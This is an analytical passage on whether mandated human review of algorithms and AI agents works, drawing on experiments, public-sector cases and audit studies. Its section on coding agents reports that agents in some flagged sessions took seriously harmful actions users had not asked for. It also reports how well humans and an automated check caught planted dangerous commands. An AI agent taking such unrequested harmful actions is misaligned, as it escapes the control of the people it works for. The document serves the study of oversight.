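Green's second point is that a rule requiring human review makes a doubtful system look acceptable even if the reviewer can't catch the errors. An agency that would otherwise have to defend an unreliable algorithm can answer that a person checks every decision. The policy gives a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline employee who approved the output. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* that Green said overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to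 review.

The argument needs both steps. If reviewers caught most errors, their approval would be a good reason to trust the system. If reviewers were useless but everyone knew it, the rule would waste money without misleading anybody. Most of the evidence below concerns the first step, which is an empirical claim.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

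Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that morning, and a presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant. Its report nevertheless stated that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers blamed human error.

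Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to what they could have known. The case also points to a risk in Article 14's override, because people who lack information can do more harm with an override than without one. These operators had a working override and used it to turn off the system that was working correctly.

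Elish picked her cases because they show the pattern, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs. Her article opens with a newer case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. When Elish wrote, the safety driver was facing a possible manslaughter charge.

### Do a person and an AI system do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The paper reports 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

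People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured results would therefore, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as human-in-the-loop mandates usually require.

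One set of experiments in the review shows the split clearly because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on every task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Someone who can't tell a fake hotel review from a real one has no good way of telling when the AI is wrong.

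This weakens the case for oversight as a long-term plan. As AI systems improve, reviewers go from improving the results to making them worse on more tasks, as the arithmetic of deference also implied for judges.

Newer models have not changed the pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the earlier review in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which it had included. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters didn't test the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and had a model from a different family check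 more.

Both reviews measure average performance, so a reviewer with a negative g could still be worth having if they catch rare, dangerous errors. The tasks in these experiments rarely contain such errors. Testing whether reviewers catch them requires experiments that deliberately include them.

### Seven seconds to save a drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people without special expertise to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights. In each flight, an alarm signalled trouble, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI had greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

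In the first nine flights, the AI's help improved safety only when it left participants a single option. The AI always kept the correct action available, so these participants made significantly better decisions than everyone else. Participants with two options did no better than those with six. The AI removed the worst options first, and participants may already have been avoiding those.

On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, participants who had only ever had one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six, so a designer can apparently remove many bad options before people stop feeling that the decision is theirs. People in all groups could reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they did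 so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

The experiment had no real consequences, and the participants were not trained operators. Its results still point to a difficult choice for anyone considering a mandate for human oversight. If the system is reliable enough to narrow the decision to one action, the overseer adds nothing to safety and knows it. Elish's cases suggest that the public may blame the overseer anyway. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all in that situation.

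### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents make the problem larger because they take many small actions, any of which could be harmful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

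*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show that they miss errors, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the requests were safe. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than error, but users evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does.

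Anthropic paid for an experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

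Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check on whether the agent may proceed. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The people caught only six that auto mode missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic's figures deserve some suspicion because the company sells Claude Code and was defending a decision to stop asking users for approval. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, a tester who read each command should have caught far more than one in seven of the dangerous ones, since they were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

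Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model did the grading.

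Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder covered in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions of the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to 9 percent. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may well be a better use of their attention. The figures can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

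They probably could not have kept up otherwise. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A programmer who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on them. The agent would sit idle during that time, though people use agents mainly because they work without waiting. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks in when needed. He goes back to reviewing each item when the agent's work affects other teams.

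That engineer is rationing his attention, and Anthropic similarly still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. When auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The hardest cases may therefore still reach a tired reviewer, though repeated blocks are at least a sign that something is wrong.

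The AI Act will be of limited help here. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The paper also finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run on their own.

### When review helps

The case for human review is stronger than these results suggest. If a society decides that a machine may not sentence a defendant or refuse a pension by itself, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and in both meta-analyses the person with AI did better. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. A deployer whose reviewers approve everything would struggle to show that it complied, so evidence of bad oversight can be a reason to enforce the rule rather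 than drop it.

Green could reply that somebody would first have to notice that the oversight was bad. In practice, a reviewer who approves everything leaves the same records as one who has nothing to object to.

The experiments suggest that reviewers are likely to be useful when they have information the system lacks. The bird-watchers did, and so does a doctor who has examined the patient when the software has only the scan. There is weaker evidence that dividing the task may work better than having the person check all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but the studies differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments. The 2024 review had found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to settle the question.

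Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 review, they were correlated with larger gains over people working alone, but again this doesn't show that they caused the gains.

Time also matters, but the participants who spent 20 minutes checking each of GPT-4's answers showed that more of it does not guarantee better review. Repetition seems to wear people down. The testers' catch rate fell by about two thirds over a session of nearly all harmless prompts. A deployer could therefore show reviewers fewer, more important cases, provided that the selection process doesn't discard the dangerous ones.

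Feedback on reviewers' decisions gets less attention than it should. A programmer who approves a bad plan may find out the same afternoon, when the program fails, but a recruiter who accepts the software's rejection of a good applicant will probably never find out and can repeat the mistake for years. Without some record of which decisions were wrong, neither the recruiter nor the employer can know whether the review is catching the software's errors.

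Authority to overrule the system is the easiest condition to write into a job description and probably the easiest to fake. If employees must write a justification to overrule the system but can agree with it in one click, they will learn that their employer prefers them to agree.

### Testing the overseer before relying on one

Since these conditions vary from one workplace to the next, it makes sense to test the reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this. It defines oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve that. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to intervene on wrong outputs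 and leave right ones alone, up to the point where the person and the system together do better than either alone.

Handover, error detection and synergy each call for a different test. A company that relies on handover should measure how quickly and safely people take control. To test error detection, a company can plant known errors in ordinary work, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. A claim of synergy requires comparing the human-AI team against the AI working alone, which most experimenters did not do.

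A small study with planted errors can show how well a reviewer catches mistakes. If the reviewer catches all of 20 planted errors, and the errors are a fair sample, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true catch rate is at least about 86 percent, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. If the reviewer catches only three, the company learns that the reviewer probably misses most errors. Making the sample fair is difficult, because planted errors have to resemble the real ones, including kinds nobody has thought of, and be rare enough that the reviewer doesn't start expecting them.

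Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects one report in real time, a developer checks thousands of cases for signs that the system is getting worse, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Some failures are not visible to the person reviewing individual cases. If a hiring tool ranks women slightly too low, each ranking may look reasonable, and only someone with the combined figures will see the problem. Gaube and colleagues provide a first version of a template for recording who does what in each layer. A completed template would describe an oversight arrangement but would not show that it works.

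*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover a requirement such as effective human oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. Finding out whether they would press the button requires an experiment with those staff in their workplace, repeated when the system or the workload changes.

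Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical support for any human review it proposed. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This would move the burden of proof from the person harmed by a bad decision to the agency that wants the system. It would also require a body with enough skill and independence to judge the agency's evidence and reject it.

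## What happens when human review is required of overloaded public offices?

Governments have paired scoring systems with human reviewers in employment offices, police stations and benefit agencies, where staff have many cases and little time. Records from these offices show how often the reviewers disagreed with the systems. A low rate of disagreement, like the 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, doesn't by itself prove that review failed. It is more informative alongside how long officials spent on each case, what information they could see, and how often the result later turned out to be wrong.

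### Five minutes with a counsellor

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person and ticked standard answers to 16 questions. The software took eight more answers from existing records and calculated the profile. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to nearly all regular programmes and had no right of appeal.

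Counsellors could change the profile but hardly ever did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing changes in 0.58 percent of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that later research puts the rate below 4 percent. Almost half of the counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew about it but still seldom used it.

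In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Accepting the program's profile took no extra time. To change it, a counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. A message highlighted in green warned that the system recorded all changes.

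The override rate misses some of the judgement that counsellors exercised. They chose how to phrase the questions, which ones to skip and which box came closest to the answer. The list of obstacles to finding work had no box for homelessness, so one counsellor sometimes ticked "too much competition" instead. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Staff mostly departed from the system at a stage where they didn't have to justify it and the jobseeker couldn't see what they had ticked.

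### Police officers who can only raise the score

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his current or former partner will attack her again. A police officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions. The system then assigns one of five risk levels, which determines her protection, from follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance. Eticas audited the system without access to the code or the original data. Its report, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), explains that officers may raise the level but not lower it, and cites a 2014 study that found they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases. Officials gave the same figure a decade later in a New York Times investigation, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

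*Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025) reports that by January 2025 VioGén had 31,352 police users, who had made more than 7.1 million assessments. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is assigned more than 100 victims. Under the rules that Eticas describes, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days, medium-risk cases every 30 days and high-risk cases every seven days. Moving a woman from low to medium risk therefore doubled the number of reassessments and added protection duties, and officers could not lower another score to free up time. This may discourage some of them from raising scores, though we can't tell how many from the 95 percent figure.

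Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times found scores for 98 murdered women in the reports of a Spanish judicial agency, and 55 of them (56 percent) had been rated at negligible or low risk, the levels at which the police do least. In 2024, 83 percent of all active cases were rated at those levels. The women who were killed had tended to score higher than average, so the score does carry some information.

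The ministry objects that some of these homicides happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 percent of cases since 2007. VioGén may have contributed to this drop, but Eticas points out that legal and ethical constraints rule out a control group, so its effect is hard to measure.

After one of the killings, Spain's National Court ordered the ministry to pay the victim's family 180,000 euros, Courthouse News reported. The woman, who lived near Seville, had reported her husband in September 2016 and asked for protection. She was refused, and he stabbed her to death the next month. Accounts differ on what the officers did. According to The Star, VioGén rated the risk as negligible. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm rated it as low, and the officers recorded it one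 level lower without making further inquiries. If that is right, they overruled the system and made its answer worse, which a ban on lowering scores would have prevented. The judge who denied a restraining order cited the risk score, so the judge's review depended on the police assessment.

A new protocol that took effect on 30 June 2025 abolishes the lowest risk level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. This raises the minimum protection a woman can get when an officer accepts a wrong score, without relying on officers to catch more wrong scores.

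### What Michigan's error rates can show

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and set penalties. MiDAS decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed every fraud finding from that period that the claimant had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

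These figures don't establish that human review cut the error rate in half, because the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random. The referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The figures also cover only people who received a penalty, so the 22,589 don't include accusations that an investigator dismissed.

The published figures are consistent with investigators catching about 86 percent of false accusations or none of them. Suppose that both groups started with 85 false accusations in every 100, and that investigators upheld all 15 sound ones. For 44 percent of the remaining findings to be false, about 12 false ones must have survived, since 12 out of 27 is 44 percent. The investigators would then have caught 73 of the 85, or 86 percent. But if the referred cases were better founded to begin with, the investigators could have dismissed nothing and the figures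 would be the same.

The word "investigator" may overstate what staff did in these cases. While the review was under way, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said only that the cases had "some level of staff involvement" (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It did not give the staff's caseload or time per case. The agency appears to have been overstretched. A September 2014 report quoted by Government Technology found that old cases took up 33 percent of its workload and that the backlog was likely to continue.

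In most reversed cases, the agency still concluded that claimants had been overpaid, but that they had not meant to cheat. That distinction matters a great deal to someone facing a fraud penalty. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The comparison does show that involving a person was not enough. Agency staff had handled nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and a 2017 agreement in a federal lawsuit made the change binding. Human decisions were not reliably right either. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard, though people often bring new facts to an appeal.

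### Robodebt and the removal of the reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from the process of checking welfare recipients' incomes. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer used to review the file manually. Officers handled about 20,000 such files a year, chosen for the size of the discrepancy and the likelihood of overpayment, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), which cites the official inquiry.

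Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would truthfully declare no income in the second half. Averaging would give them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake at once. An expert witness to the inquiry, writing for Austaxpolicy, notes that averaging was especially unsuited to students and people without standard full-time hours.

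Recipants had to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand those documents itself. Checking had therefore moved from an official with access to the file and legal powers to a person who might have neither the records nor any way to make a former employer supply them. People who didn't respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

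The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as used in the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The people with authority to stop the scheme continued it even though complaints had shown where the errors were. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

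### An error that officials admitted but did not fix

Officials in Telangana, an Indian state with more than 30 million residents, used to visit homes and check documents before deciding whether a family qualified for subsidised food. The state's Samagra Vedika system combines up to 30 government databases to assess whether families qualify. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) explains that from 2016 officials also had to consult the system before deciding, and could depart from its result only by giving reasons and evidence. The investigation gives no caseload or override rate for these officials.

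The system has to work out whether similar names in different databases belong to the same person. It confused Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Car owners don't qualify for subsidized rice, so she lost the subsidy that let her family buy it at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40. With help from a charity, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials agreed that the system had made a mistake but refused her again, saying the family's income was too high. The investigation found that claim was untrue. No official had visited the three-room house where she lived with 12 relatives.

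In another case, Telangana's High Court found in November 2023 that a woman was eligible for a food card, but only once the state issued new ones. An official who agreed with her could not have fixed this by correcting a database. When the state invited applications the following January, it used the same system to check them, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

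Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards from 2014 to 2019. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of those cancellations, since the food programme only began using it in 2016. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check the cancelled cards through field verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. This isn't the error rate for all cancelled cards. People who had wrongly lost a card were probably more likely to apply, which would make the figure too high, but officials may also have rejected valid applications, as they did Bee's.

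### Why officials let wrong results stand

From experiments on automation bias, we would expect few overrides in all these offices. But in *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues from the Polish case that research has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. She finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affect how well caseworkers oversee a system. Separating these causes is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

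Lack of time is easiest to see in Poland, where counsellors had only seconds to investigate a doubtful answer. Spanish police seem to have relied on VioGén more when the pandemic increased their workload, according to research that Eticas cites, although other things also changed at that time. More staff would help if the extra hours were spent examining cases.

Extra hours are less useful if the official lacks the relevant information. A woman in southern Spain told the New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because fear and shame kept her from telling them everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, the information entered into VioGén changed, which raised her score to extreme and got her constant protection. In Poland, the ministry kept the scoring formula secret until a court ruled against it in 2016, so a counsellor who doubted a profile would have had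 trouble tracing the reason for it.

Fear of punishment can discourage officials from overriding a system even if nobody is ever punished. The Polish system recorded every change and required an explanation only when officials disagreed with it. There is a reasonable argument that such rules help prevent corruption, since someone could bribe an official to make an unexplained override. Telangana's information technology secretary said that in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. An office could keep the record and remove the bias toward agreement by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, suggests having people state their own decision before they see the system's.

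Lack of authority is a different problem, which training will not fix, because the official may already know exactly what is wrong. Polish counsellors could legally change any profile, but Spanish officers could change a score in one direction only, and a sympathetic official in Telangana had no new card to give out.

We can't tell from these offices how much each cause contributed. Polish counsellors were short of time and also had the green warning in front of them. The ministry could have separated the two causes by dropping the written justification in some offices without changing their caseloads.

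### When the design does the harm

Some of these systems, most clearly Poland's, might have done much the same harm with excellent reviewers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that the ministry had adjusted the formula to place 60 percent of the unemployed in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others. It later changed the target to 70 percent in the second profile and 15 percent in each of the others, and expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. The ministry could move hundreds of thousands of people by adjusting the formula, while counsellors, working one profile at a time, changed 0.58 percent of profiles.

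In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) also found that the ministry had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. A counsellor with a whole afternoon for each person could have corrected many profiles, but could not have created places on the programmes. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place. Better review would have shared out the places more fairly, but most people would still have gone without one.

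The thresholds for Spain's risk levels were also set partly to keep the number of cases at each level proportionate to the resources available for protection. Police can't guard everyone, so some limit is unavoidable. But if officers raised every score that worried them, their stations wouldn't have enough patrols.

The argument is weaker for Michigan. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes MiDAS as a system meant to save money partly by removing human review from the claims process, so its design was at fault. But most of the reversed findings depended on whether the claimant had intended to cheat, and a competent investigator could have settled many of those cases correctly by phoning the claimant and asking.

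The old manual review would have caught many of Robodebt's false debts, because an officer would have looked for evidence of when the person earned the money. But it would not have made income averaging lawful. An officer who recognised the legal problem would have had to refuse to apply the policy at all, and reviewing individual cases gives nobody the power to suspend a policy.

This supports the demand in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that an agency justify a system before adding a reviewer to it. Courts are an uncertain substitute for that requirement. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against profiling in 2018, and a later government withdrew it, but the tribunal's objection was that the rules on personal data were in a regulation instead of a statute, which the ministry could have fixed while keeping its quotas.

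Better working conditions for reviewers would have been useful in Poland, even though they could not have fixed the design. If counsellors had been free to disagree with the formula, and had done so in a fifth of cases, the ministry would have had evidence that it was wrong. Instead, more than 99 percent of the profiles in the ministry's log were unchanged.

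## When can a third-party audit be believed?

An office whose reviewers approve nearly everything is unlikely to judge its own reviews well. In a third-party audit, an outside body judges them instead. The people who rely on the auditor's conclusion usually can't see the evidence behind it, so they need another reason to believe the auditor.

A useful audit requires access, a method that measures what matters, the competence to apply it, a truthful report, and a reader with the power to act on that report. Outsiders can't easily tell when one of these is missing, because a laboratory that made up its measurements can issue the same certificate as one that took them.

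### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on truthful reporting comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model, which New York City also adopted for its audits of hiring software. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

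On paper the scheme had strong safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits produced unreliable information. Plants also paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required readings.

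The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor drawn at random. A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small margin. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an unannounced second measurement at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the back-checks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

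A 20 percent chance of a check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds because the risk accumulates across plants. An auditor who invents the readings at one plant will probably get away with it, but one who does so at ten plants, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a check, has only an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of escaping every time. A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and the check proves little, since a factory's pollution changes from week to week, so the researchers averaged the differences over many readings. Honest errors tend to cancel out, while deliberate ones mostly go in the same direction.

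Late in the second year they also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. Many of the reported figures were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones.

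The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Gujarat already had people who knew how to measure pollution, but the old rules gave them little reason to do it. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 percent of audits under the new rules reported readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks.

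About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends on a few very high readings among the comparison plants, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to about 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

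Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

### Why the reform came as a package

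A government with a small budget might want to adopt only part of the reform, but the experiment doesn't show which part to choose, because every plant under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Each part is also likely to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of the measurements. A higher fee without back-checks would let auditors pocket the difference or share it with the plant.

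Weaker evidence suggests that pay for accuracy and back-checks each had a separate effect. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, although other things could have changed that year. Firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that a second measurement could happen there too.

The reform needed a regulator able to run it. The Pollution Control Board certified the auditors, ordered plants to accept the new rules and punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. But the researchers assigned the auditors, raised the money for their fees and hired colleges to do the extra back-checks at the comparison plants. In a permanent scheme, officials would have to take over these jobs and stop the back-checkers from colluding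 with auditors as they got to know each other. The researchers estimate a gross cost of $1,300 per plant and a gross benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Breast implants that the certifier did not test

An honest auditor can still miss the danger by examining the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in the European Union after TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved its quality system. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet the required quality standards.

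According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unauthorised silicone.

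PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, so the audit could have failed without anyone at TÜV Rheinland lying. The certifier checked documents that described how PIP was supposed to make implants. A competent auditor of a dangerous product also needs to know what evidence would expose a manufacturer who departs from the documents, and needs a mandate broad enough to collect it. The court held that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or test products unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The EU's later Medical Device Regulation requires surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product.

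### What AI evaluators get to see

AI developers have more control over access than PIP did, because anyone could have bought an implant and cut it open. A company that keeps its model's weights private decides who may look inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examined outside assessments of the most capable models as of late 2025. Most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. They rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of a test, which invalidated the earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded.

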